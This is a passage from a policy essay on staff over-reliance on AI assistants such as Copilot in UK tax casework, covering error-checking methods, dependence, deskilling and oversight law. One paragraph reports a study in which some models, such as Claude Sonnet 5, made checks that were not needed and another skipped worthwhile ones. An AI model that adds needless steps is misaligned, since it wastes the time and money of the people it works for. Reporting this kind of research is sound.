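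The experiment in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to office writing. In it, 214 people completed writing tasks with an AI system that produced a plan as well as a draft. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and added no mental load. Participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Asking both questions may have been worse than asking one. An employer that surveyed its staff to choose between these questions could easily pick the less effective one.

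Before opening the assistant's draft of a letter, a caseworker could note the decision, the deadline and the main reason. This might take a minute, whereas writing the whole letter first would defeat the purpose of the assistant. The note would also give the employer a record of her first answer, which it otherwise lacks. The employer could compare that answer with the assistant's and measure how often she switches to a wrong one.

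### Training people on specific faults

HMRC's 90-minute course reaches every licence holder, but its effect depends on what it teaches. Blanchard and colleagues report an experiment, covering three kinds of task, in which people caught more errors and relied on AI more appropriately when they had descriptions of where the system tended to fail. A caseworker who learns that the system often leaves out scanned letters knows what to look for, whereas a warning that it can make mistakes applies equally to every line.

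Training people to get more out of an AI tool may make them catch fewer of its errors. In "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem they had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it correctly, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short introduction to using it. The result deserves more weight than one from students because these were professionals doing realistic work. But it comes from a single problem and an old model, and better prompting can still help with tasks the model does well.

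An employer has to look for an AI assistant's faults before it can write a useful list of them. The list will go out of date when the supplier updates the model, and staff who trust an old list may stop looking for new faults.

### Making errors cheaper to find

If staff skip checks because checking takes too long, making checks quicker should help more than telling staff to be vigilant. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants looked for the true exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route, which passed through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

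Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help even in the largest mazes, because following them took so much effort. When the software turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

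The blue route is less impressive than it sounds, because software that can detect a route through a wall could reject the answer without involving a person. Offices should use this kind of software wherever they can. For example, a program could compare every deadline in a letter with a maintained table and stop the letter if any don't match.

Most statements need a person's judgement, so an aid can at best shorten the search. Showing the relevant sentence of guidance beside the draft would probably work better than a link, because few people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues used the links. In the earlier example, a £3 check was worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about £214. If the aid cuts the check's cost to 50p, that threshold drops to about £36. Such an aid doesn't require people to become more suspicious, so it need not make them reject good drafts, but it won't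 reveal a letter that the summary left out.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb in the bags they search. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener that the threat was fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that regulators in many countries require it and that managers also use it to identify weak screeners. The researchers warn that unrealistic pictures could make it less effective.

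In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on students looking for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback on those, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and raised hardly any false alarms. But in an experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the researchers had planted each kind. A team that plants only wrong deadlines may therefore get better at spotting wrong deadlines but still miss omitted letters.

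A simulation of breast screening was less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared planted targets with a second human reader at the same total workload. In the more realistic of its two experiments, people found a larger share of targets when some were planted, but they also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a target without clearly getting better at recognising one. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. However, their groups were small, and planting did about as well as a second reader, which is an expensive safeguard.

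Airports have shown baggage screeners planted images of threats for years, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how much, if at all, this helps them catch more threats. Screeners have missed as many as 95% of threats, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same idea for AI assistants. In a reliance drill, an employer secretly adds a mistake to the assistant's output and checks whether the user catches it. The software must block the output before it can do harm. Afterwards someone explains the drill to the user, and people who keep missing errors get training. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills could make staff anxious, push them towards unmonitored tools or make them reject good advice, and they have not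 yet tested the proposal.

One example is a doctor's email assistant that plants an error in one message in a thousand. Someone who sees 23 outputs a month, as in the trade department's pilot, would see one planted error in more than three years. Becker's students saw a planted target in one of every six displays. To change behaviour, planted errors may therefore have to be so frequent that staff would spend significant time reading messages that nobody will send.

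Hunter and colleagues compare drills to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. Field trials of these emails have had discouraging results. Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months in "Phishing in Organizations" (2022). The training page shown to employees who fell for a fake email seemed to make them more likely to fall for later ones.

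Planted errors may be more useful for measuring how many errors staff catch. Suppose a team plants 50 errors in a month, and staff catch 20 of them (40%) and also correct 32 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 80 real errors (32 ÷ 0.4), and staff missed about 48. This estimate will be too low if planted errors are more obvious than real ones.

### A second AI system as checker

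An AI checker can read every letter in seconds and doesn't get tired. Say 20 letters in 1,000 are wrong, and the checker flags 70% of those and 5% of the good ones. It flags 14 wrong letters and 49 good ones. A person who reads only these 63 can find most of the errors while reading about a sixteenth of the letters.

This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the first assistant's. If 12 of the 20 errors come from an outdated page of guidance that both systems search, the checker will approve all 12 and catch only about 6 of the other 8. Staff who still believe it catches 70% of errors may read less carefully and let more errors through than before.

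Models tend to make the same mistakes. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checking model from another supplier may therefore help less than giving it different evidence, such as the taxpayer's original file and a current copy of the guidance. People share errors too. Chen and Howe cite earlier research in which a second person searching for rare targets tended to miss the same ones the first person had missed.

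A checking agent may also have to decide which work to check. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (October 2026), Chu and Huang tested seven models on 324 simulated collaborations with an unreliable partner. The models had to decide when to rely on the partner, pay for a check, offer help or take over. The rules stated every cost and probability, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at each of three steps. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of scenarios, and the weakest model did so in 57%.

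Most of the models made checks they didn't need. In 32 scenarios where checking wasn't worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Often the result could not have changed what the model should do next. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped worthwhile checks in 8 of 42 cases, which is a more dangerous fault.

Sol's score is evidence that a model can apply a checking rule almost perfectly when it has all the numbers. Offices rarely have all those numbers. The test also didn't involve finding errors in text, so a model that allocates checks well could still miss a wrong date in a letter.

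### Fifty people and a hundred checks

In an invented example, a team of 50 caseworkers sends 1,000 letters a week, 20 each. After the caseworkers have read their own letters, 20 of the 1,000 are still wrong. The team has time for colleagues to check 100 letters before they go out, which takes ten hours at six minutes each. For simplicity, a check always finds the error.

If the team picks the 100 letters at random, it catches two of the 20 errors on average. It also learns the error rate, but slowly, because two errors in 100 letters could mean a true rate from 0.2% to 7%. After 12 weeks, with 24 errors in 1,200 letters, the range narrows to between 1.3% and 3%.

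Suppose the team can identify 100 high-risk letters a week, such as appeals and large penalties. Eight of these are wrong, and each error would cost £500. Among the 900 routine letters, 12 are wrong, and each error would cost £50.

| How the team uses 100 checks | Errors caught, out of 20 | Loss prevented, out of £4,600 |
|---|---|---|
| All letters at random | 2 | £460 |
| All high-risk letters | 8 | £4,000 |
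| 80 high-risk and 20 routine, at random within each group | 6.7 | £3,210 |

Sampling by risk prevents almost nine times as much loss as random sampling. But a team that reported the 8% error rate in its sample as its overall rate would overstate the overall rate fourfold. It would also learn nothing about routine letters, so if an update raised the number of wrong ones from 12 a week to 45, the team's results would look the same.

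The mixed plan gives up about a fifth of the benefit to avoid this. Over four weeks, the 80 routine checks would normally find about one error, or about four after the bad update. The team can still estimate its overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of the letters (0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1.3% = about 2%). The routine sample will also show whether the team has misjudged which letters are risky.

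Checks also give caseworkers feedback that they otherwise lack. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people needed such feedback before they would rely less on a bad assistant. With random sampling, a caseworker has two letters checked a week and would learn of one of her own errors about once in 25 weeks. If the team shares every error it finds, without names, she hears of two a week. The team should also report how many letters were right, because if staff hear only about errors, they may start rewriting good drafts.

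The same sample is a poor way to rank individuals. After 12 weeks, each person has had only 24 letters checked. If everyone's true error rate is 2%, about four of the 50 people will have two or more errors by chance. Someone whose true rate is 6% has a 23% chance of having no errors in the sample.

Knowing that someone may check can itself change how people work. In "Accountability and Automation Bias" (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a flight simulator made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. This was again a laboratory study.

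None of the studies described here measured whether forcing steps, reliance drills or audits reduce errors in the letters an office sends. An employer could test a remedy by assigning it to some teams at random, then having people who don't know which teams have it check letters from all of them. The checkers should count good drafts that staff spoiled or needlessly rewrote, as well as errors that got through.

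To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, the checkers would need to read about 2,300 letters from each group, and more if errors cluster within teams. At 100 checks a week per team, one team would need most of a year, while 46 teams could finish in a week. HMRC has enough licence holders for 560 teams of 50. Spreading the checks over several months, though, would stop one faulty page of guidance from deciding the result.

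## Why is an assistant hard to withdraw once staff depend on it?

If HMRC tested several ways of checking Copilot's summaries of long files and found that none made caseworkers catch enough errors, it would have good reason to stop using Copilot for summaries. An administrator could probably switch the feature off in an afternoon, but by then staff would be in the habit of using it. Managers might have redesigned the work around it and promised the savings to the Treasury. The department's AI agents would run on one supplier's software, and some staff might no longer be able to write a good summary on their own. There is fairly good evidence that staff form such habits, mixed evidence that they lose skills, and thin evidence that budgets come to depend on the savings.

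### Habit

The Government Digital Service found that after three months, 82% of users in the cross-government trial did not want to go back to working without Copilot, and 63% believed their productivity would fall if they lost it. At least 19% therefore wanted to keep Copilot without saying they would be less productive otherwise. They may have had good reasons, such as finding the work less tedious. But wanting to keep a tool doesn't prove that people depend on it. The Digital Transformation Agency found that 86% of participants in the Australian government's trial wanted to carry on with Copilot, but only a third used it daily.

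Microsoft's survey of 1,300 Copilot users, including its own employees, doesn't support the company's claim that the habit forms in 11 weeks. Microsoft concluded that by then most people say the tool improves their productivity, enjoyment of work, work-life balance and meeting load. Among people who had used Copilot for more than ten weeks, 75% reported being more productive and 57% enjoying work more, but only 34% reported better work-life balance and 37% fewer meetings. The survey also left out people who had given up on Copilot, so satisfaction could rise with time even if nobody formed a habit.

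Renewals are better evidence, because they cost money. Microsoft reports that nine of the 12 organisations in the cross-government trial chose to keep their licences. They may have done so out of habit or because the assistant was useful. The figure also suggests that the other three were still able to give theirs up after three months.

Some of the clearest signs of habit come from experiments that required people to work without AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task they submitted. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

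In METR's previous experiment, in early 2025, AI made experienced developers 19% slower on average. One of them hesitated to take part again, explaining, "I really like using AI!" People can evidently grow attached to a tool whether or not it speeds them up. But METR thinks AI was probably making developers faster by early 2026, in which case their reluctance to give it up was sensible.

People may keep using AI after it is banned. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that in a pilot for a study of how people learn to code, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. If HMRC withdrew Copilot, some staff might turn to chatbots that HMRC doesn't monitor, just as staff at West Midlands Police used Copilot without authorisation.

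### Work, budgets and suppliers

People change how they work once they expect to have an assistant. Some developers told METR that they chose different kinds of tasks when working with AI agents, to suit the agents' strengths. Microsoft advises managers to tell staff who miss a meeting to ask AI for a recap instead of listening to the recording. If a team stops taking minutes because AI can provide recaps, and then loses the assistant, it will have no record of its meetings until somebody starts taking minutes again.

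An assistant could become much harder to withdraw once budgets are based on the time it saves, though this is mostly conjecture. Microsoft converted the time savings reported in the cross-government trial into the working time of 1,130 civil servants a year. The Government Digital Service could not establish how people had spent the time they saved. If departments cut 1,130 posts based on Microsoft's figure, and the true saving was HMRC's 60 minutes a week instead of 130, they would be about 600 people short with Copilot and 1,130 short without it.

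An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human reviewing AI output (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). A department that can't spare people to review a tool's work will also struggle to find people to replace the tool.

The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic is the best-documented case of dependence on one AI supplier. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. PBS reported that President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once but gave the Pentagon six months because it had already built them into military systems. Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work. Fortune (2026) reported that one official recalled the leadership's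 alarm at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

Air Force Times (2026) reported that some military users were slow to stop using Claude, and others prepared to return to it once the dispute was over. They considered the alternatives worse, so they were resisting the loss of a better tool as well as change itself. They also reasonably expected that the ban might not last. In August a federal judge found the government's actions against Anthropic unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

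Customers can also lose a model without anyone deciding that they should stop using it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government placed export controls on them. A British department that relies on an American supplier has little say in such decisions.

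Participants in the Australian trial worried about becoming locked in to Microsoft, but nobody measured how hard it would be to leave. For HMRC, the difficulty probably varies by product. A letter that Copilot drafted is an ordinary Word document that anyone can edit without Copilot, but another supplier's software may not run an agent that staff have built inside Copilot. HMRC is also buying AI tools for caseworkers from Salesforce under a 15-year contract.

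### Do experienced people lose their skills?

The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. The centres then used the tool on some days and not others. The 19 doctors in the study had been practising for almost 28 years on average. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

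The drop was statistically significant, but AI may not have caused it. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised this possibility in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

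Another of the study's results also points to a cause other than working without AI. On days when the AI tool was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% from before they had it. Either the patients or the workload had changed, or doctors had become less attentive whether or not the tool was on.

A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

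| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after it was withdrawn. But the trial was too small to rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

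Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect may wear off after the tool is gone. If so, a sudden outage is a greater risk to an employer than a permanent withdrawal, which would give people time to recover their old habits.

These findings come from medicine, which is very different from office work, and even in medicine the evidence is sparse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study, which Budzyń and colleagues describe as hypothesis-generating.

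### Do newcomers learn them in the first place?

A caseworker who wrote letters for ten years before Copilot arrived could lose that skill, and someone who joined last month may never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin tested the second risk for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, by having 52 developers complete two short tasks with a programming library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

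According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but it is statistically significant either way. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is worrying because people need this ability to check an assistant's work. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

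How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write everything scored 39% on average. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65%, about as well as people without AI. They took less than three minutes longer than the first group. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked better questions.

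The experiment also can't show what participants would have known after six months in a job, as Anthropic acknowledges. They had 35 minutes, were told to work as fast as possible and took the quiz straight afterwards. It also isn't obvious that they needed to learn the library, if an assistant will always be there to use it for them.

Two other studies found similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and linked a style of practice associated with AI to slower improvement. The link did not hold for members of elite competition teams, who may use AI to supplement practice rather than replace it. People in both studies chose how much to use AI, and those who were struggling may have used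 it more.

For HMRC, the risk would build up through staff turnover. If 8% of a team left each year and new recruits always had Copilot, after five years about a third of the team would never have done the job without it. Some Australian officials likewise feared that staff would lose the ability to summarise and write, or would "lack deep knowledge of topics". Nobody has yet followed office workers for long enough to find out whether this happens.

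### When access stops overnight

In spring 2023 Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks because of a dispute over privacy. Researchers have used the ban to estimate how much programmers depended on it, by comparing activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, in Italy and elsewhere. Their answers conflict:

- *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports a drop in software releases that soon reversed.
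- *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their output rose.
- *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

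The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and people could bypass the ban with software that hid their location. The ban is therefore weak evidence about an office that has used an assistant in its email for a year, though none of the three studies found lasting damage, which is somewhat reassuring.

In a more recent diary study in South Korea, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users, six of them students, to give up language models for four working days. Participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long work would take. One adjusted her schedule or worked overtime to keep up. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

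Several participants also felt that they understood their work better, and two found colleagues more helpful than a chatbot, although participants had avoided asking colleagues for fear of being a nuisance. The researchers had chosen people who scored as dependent, and four days is too short to relearn anything, so the study describes the first week of withdrawal for the people it would affect most.

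### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with controlling new technology. Early on, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much a part of their lives that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised favouring choices that people can reverse cheaply if they prove mistaken.

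Suppose removing an assistant from a team would cost £60,000 in retraining, temporary staff and rebuilt templates. In a review, the employer finds that the assistant's errors cost taxpayers and the team £10,000 a year more than it saves. Over three years, removal would avoid only £30,000 of losses, so keeping the assistant is cheaper. The employer wouldn't have bought a tool it expected to lose £10,000 a year, but over the same three years, removing one already in use saves money only if it loses more than £20,000 a year.

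The first half of the dilemma applies to some effects of Copilot much more than others. HMRC could cheaply measure how often its summaries are wrong, so if it doesn't know, it has chosen not to find out. Nobody can measure today whether new caseworkers will be able to judge an appeal without help in 2031. The dilemma is therefore a strong reason to protect skills before there is proof that people are losing them, but it does little to justify not counting errors.

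### When dependence is harmless

People often depend on good tools, and are usually right to. HMRC could not go back to collecting tax with paper ledgers, and nobody expects its staff to practise long division in case their calculators fail. Participants in the Korean study compared working without a language model to living without a dishwasher or a car. On this view, Copilot's users are showing that it works when 63% of them expect to be less productive without it, and requiring them to stay able to work without it would waste time they could spend helping taxpayers.

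Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in a published reply to the Polish study, under the same title. They write that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is unavailable or misleading.

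That condition makes Copilot different from a calculator. A calculator is right every time, so someone who has forgotten long division can still rely on it safely. Copilot's summaries are sometimes wrong, and checking one means reading the file and working out what matters in it. A caseworker stops practising that skill when Copilot writes the summaries. If she loses it, she can neither write the summaries herself nor check Copilot's, a risk that doesn't arise if she forgets how to lay out an agenda.

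Dependence is also more dangerous when the supplier can change or remove the tool at short notice and there is no substitute. By these tests, a department could depend on Copilot for meeting notes indefinitely without much harm, but should be much more reluctant to depend on it for reading appeals.

### What a workable fallback needs

A fallback doesn't have to replace everything the assistant does. Suppose the team of 50 that sends 1,000 letters a week could send only 900 without the assistant. If it deals with the 100 high-risk letters first, a two-week outage leaves 200 routine letters waiting but no appeals. The team needs to agree that order beforehand and keep its templates and current guidance accessible without the assistant. It also needs enough staff. If the employer has already cut posts to match the time saved, the backlog will keep growing until the assistant returns.

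The team should practise working without the assistant, because people misjudge how long work takes unaided. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regularly working with the AI switched off, and auditing performance separately with and without it. If every HMRC licence holder worked without Copilot for one day in 20, the department would lose a twentieth of the time it saves. That is the equivalent of about 38 full-time staff, based on its own estimate that Copilot saves each user an hour a week. But it would learn how many errors caseworkers make unaided, which it needs to know to judge whether Copilot is an improvement. New recruits may need more practice, and people who only use Copilot for meeting notes need none.

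For a planned withdrawal, HMRC should be able to switch off one use of the assistant at a time, so that a dyslexic member of staff doesn't lose help with emails because of a problem with file summaries. It should also decide in advance what error rate would lead it to suspend a use, and who can order the suspension. Once a budget depends on the savings, the people responsible for it will have a strong reason to argue for a higher limit.

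A second supplier would help in a case like the Pentagon's, but only if staff have tried its product on real work and can move their agents and instructions to it. If HMRC withdrew Copilot for making too many errors, a second supplier would help less, because its model may well make the same ones, and HMRC would need caseworkers who can still read the file themselves.

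## What do the rules require, and can human oversight deliver it?

No general law requires a British employer to measure how often its AI assistant is wrong, or to plan how staff would manage without it. The rules that apply in the UK and the EU mostly rely on human oversight, on the assumption that a person who can overrule an AI system will notice when they should.

### What UK departments must do

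The UK Government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for public bodies. It says staff should verify AI output, because it isn't always accurate, and keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Nobody can review a chatbot's answers before the public sees them, so the Playbook asks for thorough testing before launch and regular checks afterwards. These principles also apply to Copilot. But the Playbook is guidance, not law, and each department decides for itself how much checking is enough.

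Departments must also publish records of some of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A record describes what the tool does, how people review its output and how anyone affected can appeal. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government published* notes that the duty covers central government and arm's-length bodies, with some exceptions. The duty applies to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. A department could reasonably leave out an assistant that staff use for email, but it would have a weaker case for doing so if caseworkers were using the same assistant's summaries to decide appeals.

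The National Audit Office found in a 2024 report that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed had deployed AI. It asked for a clear owner for the government's AI strategy, a plan for carrying it out and measures of performance. A year later, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee complained that departments had published only 33 transparency records by January 2025. They also wanted a system for gathering and sharing what departments learn from pilots. Such a system would have helped HMRC, which launched Copilot with little guidance on which tasks suit it. But a department could do all of this and still not know how often errors go undetected.

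### When is a decision automated?

Data protection law has stricter rules for decisions that a computer makes alone. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) explains that Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions. Organisations used to need a specific exception before they could automate a significant decision about someone. Now they usually don't, but they must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if the person asks. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

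The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the rules apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved. In the earlier example, Copilot left a taxpayer's hospital stay out of its summary, and the caseworker rejected his appeal. That decision is significant, but Copilot only wrote a summary and a person decided, so the rules probably don't apply.

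The rules on automated decisions could apply if the caseworker's part was a formality. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft that went out for consultation in March, covers how to tell which decisions fall within the rules. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, and their involvement must be active and genuine. A caseworker who reads only the summary still has the authority and the opportunity, but it is much harder to establish afterwards whether she genuinely considered the case.

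Organisations don't seem to apply the test consistently, as the ICO (2026) acknowledged in a draft impact assessment. The ICO had also looked at how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools, and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

Under this test, an organisation that overrates its own oversight will also deny people safeguards they should have. Someone whose case a computer decides alone has a right to human intervention. If a caseworker approved the computer's answer without thinking, the person affected has that right only if the organisation admits, or a regulator or court finds, that the caseworker's involvement wasn't meaningful. Taxpayers can appeal against a penalty under tax law anyway, but a rejected job applicant may have no similar right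 of appeal.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a useful comparison because it mentions automation bias by name, though it doesn't govern how HMRC uses Copilot in the UK. The Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work.

Article 4 covers AI assistants of every kind. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Employers must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The stated reason was that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones. A course like HMRC's 90-minute one would probably satisfy the new wording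 whether or not it helped anyone catch an error.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it on them.

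Awareness of automation bias is a low standard. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their automated aid but still followed its wrong instructions. Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but none of these articles requires anyone to report how many of its errors overseers catch.

A general drafting assistant isn't high-risk in itself. Even tax authorities in the EU can use one for penalty cases without triggering Articles 14 and 26, because the Act's preamble keeps systems for their administrative proceedings out of the law-enforcement category. But an employer that sets up a general assistant to rank job applicants changes its purpose and takes on a provider's duties. The original supplier doesn't have to hand over its technical documentation if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A manager could therefore set up such a system in an afternoon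 and leave the employer with duties it can't easily meet.

The Omnibus delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. For uses such as recruitment, they now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they take effect on 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

| Rule | Does it reach a general drafting assistant? | Position in December 2026 |
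|---|---|---|
| AI Playbook (UK) | Yes, in government | Guidance |
| Transparency record (UK) | Only if it significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with them directly | Mandatory for departments, with exceptions |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Only if it makes significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 4 (EU) | Yes | In force, weakened in July 2026 |
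| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Only in high-risk uses | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

For most of what staff do with Copilot, the rules are limited to guidance in the UK and a duty to support training in the EU. General duties still apply, such as the requirement in data protection law to keep personal data accurate. Such light rules are sensible for meeting notes but harder to justify for case summaries, which can determine the outcome of an appeal without counting as an automated decision.

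### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some ban fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. All of them depend on people recognising bad output, and Green argues from the research that people mostly can't. He concludes that the policies do harm as well as failing to help. They make flawed tools easier to adopt, because everyone can point to a human reviewer, and they let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the tools' faults.

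Suppose a tool wrongly refuses 10% of claims. A department considers that error rate too high, but buys the tool because a caseworker will review each refusal. If she catches a fifth of the errors, the department will still wrongly refuse 8% of claims, which is not much better than the rate it considered too high.

The first half of Green's argument is well supported for people who get no feedback and have little time, but he is too pessimistic about quick checks, such as looking up whether a court case exists. He supports the second half, about why officials approve tools, with examples and policy texts. Nobody has counted the tools that departments would have rejected if they could not have promised a human reviewer, but HMRC's assurance about trained caseworkers is the kind of promise he means.

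The person who gives final approval may also take the blame. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a valve had stuck open but a light on the control panel showed only that it had received the signal to close. Elish argues that the operators took much of the blame for a failure that the system's design had helped cause.

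Courts hold lawyers responsible for false citations regardless of how they arose, which is fair when a search takes two minutes. It would be much less fair to discipline a caseworker for not noticing that an AI summary left something out, if she needed four hours with the file to find it and her manager allowed her ten minutes. Her employer chose the tool, the workload and the time limit. Disciplining her would also do little for the next taxpayer, because that person's caseworker would have the same ten minutes.

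### Are people and AI better together?

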